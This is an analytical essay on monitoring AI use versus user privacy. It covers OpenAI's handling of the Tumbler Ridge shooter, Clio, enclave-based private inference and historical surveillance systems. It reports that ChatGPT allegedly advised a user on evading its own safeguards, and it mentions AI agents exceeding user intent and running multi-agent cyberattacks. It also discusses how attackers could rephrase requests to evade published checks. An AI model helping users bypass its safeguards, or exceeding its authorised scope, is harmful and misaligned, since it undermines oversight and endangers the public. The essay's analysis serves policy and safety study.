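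OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, although the risk must still be imminent and credible. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

In the letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago". This suggests that at least some of the change came before the shooting, though news coverage can give the impression that all of it came after. If so, OpenAI may have had a rule under which it would have referred this case to the police, but had already closed the case. O'Leary doesn't mention anyone applying the new criteria to old bans. After the shooting, the company promised to keep strengthening the criteria, set up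 direct contacts with the Canadian police, and get better at catching banned users who return.

Van Rootselaar had returned with a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed it, and the company found the account only after her name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

What ChatGPT told her is also in dispute. Court filings made public on 8 December quote some of the chats, and Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, mentions one from spring 2025 in which she revealed violent thoughts. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine *Mother Jones* had reported in September that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its own safeguards.

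OpenAI's lawyers accuse the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), they say ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI answer the charge that its product assisted her, but they are less helpful on whether the company should have noticed her, because 1,800 refusals is very unusual for one user. A company could count refusals for each account without anyone reading a message. Novelists and people testing a chatbot's limits would also have high counts, so a high count could only justify a closer look. It is unclear how many of the refusals came before the June 2025 ban.

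The lawyers add that she complained about updates to ChatGPT, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If she did switch, stricter refusals may have pushed her to a model OpenAI couldn't monitor instead of stopping her.

### What 200 referrals can and can't show

OpenAI published its first substantial figure for police referrals in a post on 30 October 2026. It wrote that "we made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. That is a little over two a day. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it reported roughly one in a million, or fewer, over the three months. It is clearly not referring everyone its software flags. The figure excludes people whose conversations staff read and then dismissed, who are probably far more numerous.

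Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, followed up the two news reports that OpenAI linked to as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested the farmer.

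This may well have saved a child's life, though the man denies the accusation. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. The arrest must therefore have happened around 20 June, so the referral that led to it can't have been one of the 200 from the third quarter, which began in July.

His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, sending less data made the referral less fair, because a violent sentence could be an answer to the chatbot's question or part of a story he was writing with it. Disclosing less normally protects the user, but an accused user may need the rest of the conversation to defend himself.

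A total says little about how well a company chooses whom to report. These two invented companies would publish the same number:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Real plots among them | 150 | 10 |
| Harmless people reported | 50 | 190 |
| Real plots not reported | 50 | 990 |
| Share of referrals that were right | 75% | 5% |
| Share of real plots reported | 75% | 1% |

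Company A would be doing an excellent job, while Company B would be reporting harmless people to the police and missing nearly every plot. The earlier arithmetic on rare dangers shows that false reports like Company B's are quite possible even with careful reviewers.

A rise to 400 referrals would not show progress either. It could mean that more users were dangerous, that the software had improved, or that OpenAI, facing dozens of lawsuits, had started reporting anyone who worried it. The company has a strong reason to report too many people. It can face serious legal and public consequences if it misses an attacker, whereas a harmless person who gets a visit from the police may never find out why.

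OpenAI could publish better figures, though none would be perfect, such as how many referrals led the police to find a weapon or a plan and how many the police closed without action. Some closed cases would still involve dangerous people, since police sometimes lack evidence. Missed cases are harder to count because a company may learn of one only when an attacker's name appears in the news. The most useful number for judging the decision at Tumbler Ridge would be how many accounts OpenAI bans for violent content each year without referring them to the police. The police could look at all of them if there were 300, but 300,000 referrals would swamp them, and hardly any of those accounts would belong to future killers.

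OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing error rates.

### Looking at groups instead of people

Some monitoring doesn't need to identify anyone. Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Clio*:

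1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as the topic and the language, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns the short descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Claude writes a title and a summary for each group, again leaving out anything that could identify a person. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
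4. Claude checks the summaries for private information and arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can then browse.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio recovered the correct mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for guessing. Real conversations are messier, so accuracy on them may be lower. In the privacy tests, private information became much rarer at each step and had almost disappeared from the final summaries. But Clio's privacy protection depends on a language model following its instructions and on the minimum group size. It doesn't offer a mathematical guarantee like differential privacy, and the model that checks for leaks could miss the same private information as the model that wrote the summaries.

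Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that reading them one at a time would miss. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, and the network was detectable only because so many of them were nearly identical. OpenAI also looks for organised misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including a crime group reportedly based in Cambodia.

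The features that make Clio private also make it nearly useless for finding a lone attacker. Suppose a group needs at least 50 different users before analysts can see it. If 49 people ask about the same poison, no group appears. If 5,000 people write violent stories and one of them is planning a shooting, analysts see a group called something like "violent fiction", with a summary that leaves out what sets that person apart. To act on a warning about a group, a company has to go back to individual accounts, as Anthropic must have done to remove the spammers. The grouping no longer protects users at that point, so their privacy depends on rules about who may look at their accounts and why.

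Clio could still help a company improve its ordinary monitoring. If the classifier keeps flagging a group of people who are plainly discussing a board game, the company can correct it and spare those users a human review. If a group of worrying conversations has hardly any flags, the company can correct the classifier to catch them. Each correction would improve privacy or safety with little harm to the other.

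### Who thinks the company should have called the police

OpenAI has taken somewhat different positions in public and in court. Altman wrote in a letter to a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account. On 7 December 2026, the company's lawyers asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. They said OpenAI is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person.

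The comparison is partly fair, because a therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and can ask another question, while a company sees text from a stranger. But OpenAI's reviewers had read this user's conversations closely enough to ban her, and the company now consults mental health experts on difficult cases. Its current criteria also go further than the therapist's duty as its lawyers describe it, because they don't require an identifiable victim. But OpenAI rejects the idea that a court could hold it to such a standard. If its lawyers win, the threshold will remain a company policy that OpenAI could tighten or relax on its own.

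The families want the courts to impose a duty on OpenAI. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that school staff and students filed 30 lawsuits in September, in addition to seven from victims' families. Victims and relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia sued later that month, seeking damages and a court order requiring the company to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

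Privacy has also come up in these cases as a reason not to disclose the company's own conduct. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI and the other defendants then asked the court to seal the chats quoted in the filings, citing a Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications, and British Columbia's privacy law. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found none of these reasons sufficient. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

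Corley allowed the parties to black out references to other people and operational guidance on making weapons. This is a manual form of structured transparency, because the public can examine how ChatGPT behaved without seeing bomb instructions or a bystander's name. The court has not yet decided what will happen to the complete logs.

Coverage of the shooting has given less attention to civil liberties arguments, partly because people whom a company wrongly reports rarely become public figures. Commenting on OpenAI's earlier plans for teenagers, Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* accepts that it is "not entirely wrong" to describe safety and privacy as in conflict. But it warns that people have used child safety before as a "cudgel to weaken privacy protections". The same could happen here, because a rule written for school shooters would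 give companies the staff, software and police contacts to report people for much less.

### Would cryptography have helped?

The company's software found the account, people read the conversations, and they knew enough to ban the user. Encryption didn't keep them from seeing anything. If they failed, it was in deciding what to do with that information, and most of the tools in the earlier sections don't affect that decision.

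In June 2025, attestation could have proved to a regulator that OpenAI was running its detection software, and a fuller system might have proved that the company followed its own referral rule. By OpenAI's account, both claims would have been true, so the regulator would have received a report showing no violations in a case that ended in eight deaths. Running the same monitoring inside an enclave would have better protected other users' privacy, but someone would still have had to judge how dangerous this user was.

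Splitting the decision among several people could have changed the outcome. If the allegations are right, some staff wanted to tell the police and their superiors stopped them. Had any one of five reviewers been allowed to make a referral, the superiors could not have done so. But that rule would also produce many more false reports. If each reviewer had an independent 10% chance of wanting to refer a harmless person whose case reached them, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. Requiring three of the five to agree would cut that to about 0.9%, but it might also have blocked this referral. Threshold approval can enforce whichever rule a company or legislature chooses, though a written procedure and an outside panel would provide most of the same benefit.

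Cryptography is better suited to stopping a banned user from opening a second account. Suppose each person had exactly one digital credential. When someone signed up for a service, their device would combine the credential's secret key with the service's name to produce a fixed pseudonym, and would prove in zero knowledge that it had done so correctly. The service would not learn the person's name, and other services would see different pseudonyms. A banned user who signed up again would have the same pseudonym, so the service could enforce the ban. This would have kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT unless she borrowed another person's credential. It would not have alerted the police to her or kept her off other services, and every user would have needed a credential from an authority that could refuse to issue one.

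Cryptographic commitments could help settle what happened inside OpenAI. If the company had hashed each reviewer's recommendation when it was made and given the hashes to an outsider, nobody could later rewrite the record of who wanted to call the police. Managers who know such a record exists might also be more careful about overruling their staff.

A private search like the one for the bank robber could also estimate how many cases companies miss. The police would supply an encrypted list of people charged with serious attacks, and a company would supply one of users it had banned for violence but not referred to the police. The comparison would reveal only how many people were on both lists. The company would need to know its users' real identities, which it often doesn't, and the numbers would be small. But a few matches from earlier attacks might have shown before February 2026 that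 the threshold for referral was too high.

Rechecking accounts already banned for violence would have been much simpler and had the best chance of getting this case to the police. If OpenAI had loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to the previous year's bans, and according to O'Leary, this account would have qualified. OpenAI would have had to keep banned users' conversations for longer and have staff reread some of them. That is a real loss of privacy, but only for people whose conversations reviewers had already read. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because the police would still have needed to find her, take the warning seriously and have legal grounds to act.

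## Services no one can monitor: does privacy shield dangerous use?

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI could read the conversations it had to judge, but some ways of using AI leave the provider with much less to read. The provider can run the model inside an enclave, or promise by contract to keep no records. Users can also avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machine.

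### What the provider can still check

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, already offer private inference in enclaves, according to Gloria Z. The provider can't read a request, but it may still know which account sent it, when, and the volume of traffic. Gloria Z warns that timing and volume can be enough to identify a user, so these products may route requests through relays to hide both. Hiding more of this information leaves the provider with less to monitor.

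The danger also depends on what the private service can do. WhatsApp's summaries of unread messages would hardly help someone plan a cyberattack, but a leading model that writes and runs code might. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing private inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that private inference will cover the company's most powerful models.

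Under a no-record contract, usually called zero data retention, the provider's computers handle each request in readable form, so software can screen the request and refuse it. The provider then deletes the request, though customers have to trust it to do so. The contracts can also have exceptions. OpenAI's terms, for example, allow its monitoring logs to include images and files "in rare cases". *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes private inference as a move from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems in which providers can't.

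Screening requests one at a time can miss an attack, just as it would have missed the spam network that Clio found. A hacker could use one account to request a list of the software on a company's servers, another to request a login script, and a third to get a file of passwords sorted. IT staff make the same requests, so only someone who saw all three together would have much reason to worry.

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor how people use it once they have downloaded it. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can retrain it to remove the refusals. The developer also can't take back the copies.

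| Route | Why the provider can't read old conversations | What it can still check | Can it cut off a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private inference | The enclave hides them | Accounts, traffic, and the results of any checks inside the enclave | Yes |
| No-record contract | It has deleted them | Each request as it arrives | Yes |
| Open-weight model on the user's machine | It never received them | Nothing | No |

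### Who keeps the records for the strongest models

Anthropic stopped offering no-record contracts for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, and could keep them longer for a safety investigation or if the law required it. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offered Fable 5 only to customers who agreed to this. The rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

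Anthropic predicted in its risk report that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published in August, OpenAI kept its no-record promise and introduced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The records stay on the customer's computers, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the system finds something suspicious, OpenAI receives a signal naming the type of activity but does not receive the conversation.

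Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a similar system on 1 September, and a public beta followed in November. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, and software analyses a rolling window of them. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention.

The two designs differ mainly in who receives the alert. In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic's new system sends the alert to the customer as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that the alert contains no prompts or answers, so the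 customer's security team has to look up the conversation in its own logs.

Alerting the customer works well if a thief has stolen a bank's password, or if the bank's AI agent starts breaking into databases nobody told it to touch, because the bank wants to know and will probably act. But a company planning a crime would only receive warnings about its own behaviour. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which makes this less likely, but its announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert.

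### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, and the resellers sell access to commercial models. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the hacking program currently getting the most attention.

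The NCSC's account is good evidence that open models are already useful in real attacks. It is weaker evidence that attackers choose these models to avoid monitoring, because their low price could also explain the choice. Buying access through a reseller avoids monitoring only partially at most. The AI company may still be able to read the requests, but they arrive under the reseller's account, mixed with those of other buyers.

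Other attackers seem willing to risk using monitored services. Pogorelec mentions an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Anthropic also says it has seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of these attempts, it says, involved credentials stolen from business customers, and someone using a stolen account has less reason to fear a ban.

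We can't tell from these reports what share of attackers use each route, because companies can only count the misuse they find. A company that caught 150 of the 500 attackers on its service would publish the same report whether 50 or 5,000 others were using open models.

The NCSC can learn about attacks from their victims, so it can count some that no AI company saw, but it will miss attacks that the victims haven't noticed. Martin reports that current hacking software is easy to detect and that future versions may be stealthier, so the agency's count probably overrepresents clumsy attackers. The agency also can't tell us much about someone using a private model to design a virus, since there would be no victims to report it until the virus spread.

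Because these attacks are noisy, defenders can often catch them without reading anyone's conversations with an AI. The NCSC says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it has seen.

### How many more attacks go ahead

A private service lets an extra attack go ahead only if the attacker would otherwise have used a monitored service, and the monitoring would have stopped them. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious users on monitored services. A new private service attracts 20% of them, and monitoring would have stopped 30% of those who move:

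1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60

The private service therefore lets 60 more attempts go ahead. The other 140 people who moved would have gone ahead anyway, and the 800 who stayed face the same monitoring as before.

If an equally capable open model is available, this number is much smaller. Many of the 60 would have downloaded the open model after the monitored service banned them. If 80% did so, monitoring would have permanently stopped only 12. The attackers most anxious to avoid monitoring would also probably be using the open model already, so fewer would move to the private service.

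| Situation | Attackers who move | Share that monitoring would have stopped for good | Extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open model | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Equally capable open model | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| Equally capable open model, which the most cautious attackers already use | 50 | 6% | 3 |
| No comparable open model, and mainly skilled evaders move | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| No comparable open model, and mainly people facing a ban move | 200 | 90% | 180 |

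The last two rows show that the damage a private service does depends on who moves to it. It adds little if it mostly attracts skilled attackers, who might have escaped monitoring anyway, and far more if it mostly attracts people whom a monitored service was about to ban. These figures are all invented, and nobody has good measurements to replace them.

The open model also has to be equally good at the dangerous task. If open models are six months behind at designing viruses, a private service running the best model could add a lot of risk during those six months and much less afterwards. This is a reason to apply the strictest monitoring to the newest models and relax it later. Anthropic's 30-day rule partly fits this approach, since it covers only the company's most capable models, but Anthropic doesn't say the rule will lapse once open models catch up.

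For many ordinary cyberattacks, open models have probably caught up already. Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that the weaknesses the attackers exploit are not "new or novel". Banning private inference would do little to stop these attacks.

The number of extra attempts also doesn't measure how serious they are. One more competent attempt to start a pandemic could be worse than sixty more attempts at fraud, so even the three extra attempts in the table might be too many.

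People who think unmonitored use is intolerable have a stronger reason to oppose open weights than to oppose enclaves. A provider can add checks to an enclave and close a user's account, but it can do neither for a model on someone's laptop.

### Who has good reasons to avoid monitoring

Most people who want privacy aren't attackers. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers, many of whom work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. The customers said that if a person had to review a flag, it should be one of their own employees. One firm Anthropic quotes said the new arrangement would let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before.

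Patients may need the same protection. Someone with a question about an addiction or a sexually transmitted infection may not ask it if a company will keep it for a month.

Dissidents have a different problem, because the government they fear may be able to order a company to hand over 30 days of their conversations as evidence. Encrypting the records with a key that only the user holds helps a bank with good lawyers, but it may not help a dissident, whom the police can threaten into revealing the key. Dissidents can avoid the company by running an open model on a laptop, although the police can still seize the laptop.

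Security defenders are the hardest group for a monitor to deal with. The hacking software that the NCSC describes was originally for "red teaming", in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Defenders therefore send almost the same requests as attackers, and a monitor that catches attackers will often flag defenders too. Defenders' conversations may also contain a list of unfixed weaknesses, which would be valuable to a thief. Monitoring could make everyone less safe if it pushed defenders onto worse models while attackers ignored it.

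But honest users also lose a safeguard when they avoid monitoring. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic's monitoring can detect AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Someone who runs an open model has to notice this themselves.

### Checks inside the enclave

Private inference doesn't have to mean that nothing examines the requests, because the safety filter that Gloria Z suggests could run inside the enclave. A version that could also detect patterns over time might work like this:

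1. The provider publishes the hash of each version of its software, including the safety check. Auditors examine the code.
2. The user's device confirms that the enclave is running a published version, and only then sends the request.
3. The check examines the request and the model's answer, and blocks clear violations.
4. The enclave saves encrypted notes about the account, which only an enclave running approved software can open. This step is necessary because, as Gogia points out, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something.
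5. If a pattern looks dangerous, a second private AI system reviews it. Only that system's decision leaves the enclave.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that these checks stopped 25% of the attackers who moved, while ordinary monitoring would have stopped 30%. The private service would then add 10 attempts instead of 60. This assumes the enclave is secure, but researchers have broken several such enclaves.

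#### Who writes the checks

The provider would normally write the checks. As with a secret list of pathogens, users couldn't tell whether a secret check also had political targets. But if the provider published the check, attackers could run it on their own computers and rephrase a request until it passed.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* addresses the same problem in research grants. A funding agency wants to hide its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the AI. The enclave can prove that the agency applied the declared rules to an unaltered proposal, but not that the rules were fair.

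Someone outside the company therefore has to read the secret part. A civil liberties group could look for political targets, such as protesters, and a public safety institute could test whether the check catches requests for help with weapons. Both would be necessary, because a check could pass either review and fail the other. Users would have to trust these auditors, but that is still better than trusting the provider alone.

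#### What happens after a flag

| Response | What anyone else learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Nothing | The user can rephrase it and try again |
| Close the account | That the account broke a rule | Innocent users lose their accounts, and attackers open new ones |
| Alert the provider, as OpenAI does | The type of activity | The provider can't confirm that the alert is right |
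| Alert the customer, as Anthropic does | That the software found a suspicious pattern | The customer may be the attacker |
| Show the conversation to a human | What the user wrote | Some of these users will be innocent |

False alarms are harder to correct when nobody can read the conversation. In the earlier example with 1.2 million false flags, human reviewers could have cleared most of the harmless users. A sealed service that closed accounts automatically would ban them all. A less sensitive check would flag fewer harmless users but miss more attackers.

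Appeals would help, and CBINEWS reports that OpenAI's customers can choose to share relevant data for an investigation or an appeal. A novelist could show that the murder plot was for a book, and the enclave could sign a hash of the conversation so that nobody could pass off an edited version as the original. But sharing isn't entirely voluntary if the alternative is losing the account, and a lawyer may not be allowed to share a client's secrets.

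#### Is a service that can report its users still private?

If a secure enclave checks for dangerous use and reports only a few published types of activity, the provider learns almost nothing about users it doesn't flag. But narrow checks are easy to extend through a software update, and most people will accept the update without asking what changed.

Users also need to know that they have the same version of the software as everyone else, which Gloria Z lists among the goals of private inference products. A public log of every release makes it harder for the provider to give one journalist a version that copies her messages, and relays make it harder to send her requests to a compromised machine. The same protections would hinder police with a valid warrant to monitor one suspect. They would have to get the software changed for everyone or find evidence elsewhere.

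A bank may find this private enough, because the alerts can go to its own staff. A dissident has more to lose if the government can order the provider to start reporting political organising. The public log might reveal the change, but that would protect the dissident only if they stopped using the service before the new version reported anything.

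## Past cases: surveillance and inspection systems outside AI

Nobody can tell from the design of a monitoring system whether its owners will later extend it or intruders will take it over. Older systems for tapping phones, inspecting weapons and screening orders provide some evidence, because we know what happened to them.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps and persuaded the company to switch to a new chip, called Clipper, which the government made public in April 1993. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how the police would have listened to a suspect's encrypted call:

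1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two shares and gave them to two agencies.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short package containing its serial number and the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key. The chip at the other end refused to work until it received a valid package.
3. Police with a warrant recorded the call and the package, and sent the serial number to both agencies. The two shares together unlocked the call.

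This was an early form of threshold approval, in which two holders both had to agree. But the holders, NIST and an office of the Treasury, both answered to the president. The split would therefore have protected better against a corrupt employee than against a president who wanted to eavesdrop on opponents.

In 1994 Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the strong encryption without giving the police access. The receiving chip checked each package with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random packages until one passed, and the police would get a package with no usable key in it.

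NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the flaw didn't affect users' privacy and that the trick took 28 minutes, too slow for a phone call. It added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely use something simpler, such as a device without the chip. This was probably true, but it conceded one of the critics' main objections, that the criminals the police most wanted to hear could avoid Clipper because it was voluntary.

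AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, and the government gave up on the idea by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks the chip would have failed even without the flaw, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free.

For years, encryption seemed to do little to hinder the police. In 2010 they encountered it in six of 3,194 legal wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze attributes this to investigators learning to get messages from the computers at either end. But the figures leave out any wiretaps that police didn't request because they expected encryption. Encryption also became a bigger obstacle later. By 2020, the annual report that these figures come from listed hundreds of encrypted wiretaps, most of which the police couldn't read.

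### Wiretap functions that outsiders took over

We can learn what happens to a monitoring system in everyday use from ordinary wiretap functions, which most phone networks have, but not from Clipper, which hardly operated. When the police have a court order, the phone company sets its switch, the computer that connects calls, to send them a copy of a suspect's calls.

In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software on switches at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that the software used the switches' built-in wiretap function to copy calls from about 100 phones to mobile phones the intruders controlled. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

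The manufacturer, Ericsson, also sold a program for managing legal wiretaps. The program kept a list of requested taps, which an auditor could compare with the taps active in the switch. Vodafone's switches gained the wiretap function in a software upgrade in early 2003, but the company hadn't bought the program, so it lacked the usual tool for noticing unauthorised taps.

The tool might not have been enough, because the intruders kept their list of numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory and changed the command that lists running programs. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders also changed the command that checks whether software has been altered. A machine can give false reports about its own software once someone else controls it, so attestation has to start from a part of the chip that the operator can't change.

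The intruders accidentally exposed themselves when an update to their software in January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated and found the hidden programs. Vodafone's chief executive then had the software removed, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The company also lost or destroyed access logs and visitors' books. It was later fined €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee, but nobody is publicly known to have been convicted.

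The American case is larger and harder to interpret. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires phone companies to build wiretap functions into their networks. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records, intercepted some people's private communications, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. They breached at least nine major companies, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

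The Salt Typhoon hacks of US phone companies are weaker evidence that spies will exploit wiretap systems built for the police than people often suggest. The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems* reports that officials called the wiretap system "one of several targets" and said earlier news stories had been wrong to describe it as the hackers' focus. Phone companies keep call records for their own purposes, so hackers could have stolen those even if CALEA, the law requiring phone companies to make wiretaps possible, had never existed.

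The stolen wiretap information, however, could let a foreign spy agency learn whom the FBI was watching and warn its agents. Hackers may have obtained similar information in 2026, when they broke into an FBI system that held records of whom surveillance targets had been calling. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the breach probably exposed the targets' phone numbers, although the site couldn't confirm that China was responsible. A poorly protected surveillance system can therefore reduce safety as well as privacy.

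A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 had warned the US government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks, but CISA withheld it from the public for four years. In a statement that Gallagher quotes, Senator Ron Wyden said earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. That may be too optimistic, because former officials said the hackers had used one of the weaknesses in the report only for early reconnaissance and had got in another way.

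Muffett (2025), in *Matt Blaze*, quotes Blaze's testimony to Congress after the hacks. Blaze recommended regular security tests and keeping wiretap functions off in facilities where nobody is under surveillance. He didn't ask Congress to abolish wiretaps. Schneier, in *Arguing Against CALEA*, quotes another part of the testimony, where Blaze says that the law has changed little in three decades while the networks have become much easier to attack.

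### Apple's plan to scan photos

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced a much narrower kind of monitoring, in which iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a fingerprint that stays the same after small changes, such as cropping, and compare it with a list of fingerprints that neither the phone nor its owner could read. Apple would add an image to the list only if child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied it.

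The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to every photo. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. This works like the threshold keys in which two points determine a line, but Apple used a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Apple's staff would then review the matching images and report real abuse to the authorities.

The threshold made accidental reports extremely unlikely. Apple assumed that one harmless photo in a million would match by mistake, so a person with 100,000 photos would have a 10% chance of even one false match. But this estimate didn't account for deliberately created matches. Within two weeks, researchers extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Someone could have used this method to plant harmless-looking images that matched the list, although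 Apple intended its reviewers and a second, secret check to catch them.

Fourteen security researchers, including Blaze and Anderson, set out the broader objections that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that searching people's own devices crosses an important line, because a phone holds much of its owner's life and the owner can't avoid the search by choosing another service. Apple's system would have checked only photos on their way to iCloud, but the researchers saw this limit as a policy that Apple could change, either by choice or under government order. Users also couldn't tell which images were on the list. A government could ask for images popular with its opponents to be added, and the phone would search for those in the same way. Requiring two countries to agree would help only if their governments didn't cooperate.

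The case for scanning was also strong. Each time someone shares an abuse image, it harms the victim again, and a system that looks only for known images exposes almost nothing about anyone else. Apple sent 265 reports of suspected abuse material to the US clearing house in 2020, while Facebook sent about 20 million. Facebook's figure includes many copies of the same images, and people share far more on Facebook than in private storage, but it's hard to believe iCloud had so little of this material. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that scanning on phones could protect children in encrypted services and engineers could reduce many of the risks.

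Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also began letting users encrypt their iCloud photos so that Apple couldn't read them. In 2023 it said that scanning private photos would give data thieves new ways to attack and could lead to demands to search for other things. In 2024 a group of abuse victims sued Apple for abandoning the plan.

Because the system never ran, nobody knows whether governments would have extended it. In early 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British users. The order didn't concern a list of images, but it makes Apple's promise to refuse such demands look harder to keep.

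### Counting warheads without seeing them

Nuclear inspectors have used narrow checks for decades. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked much like it inside its canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister to identify the missile without opening it.

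New START, which took effect in 2011, let American and Russian inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. If a country said an object wasn't nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The two countries carried out 328 inspections, but either could stop them. Inspections paused during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

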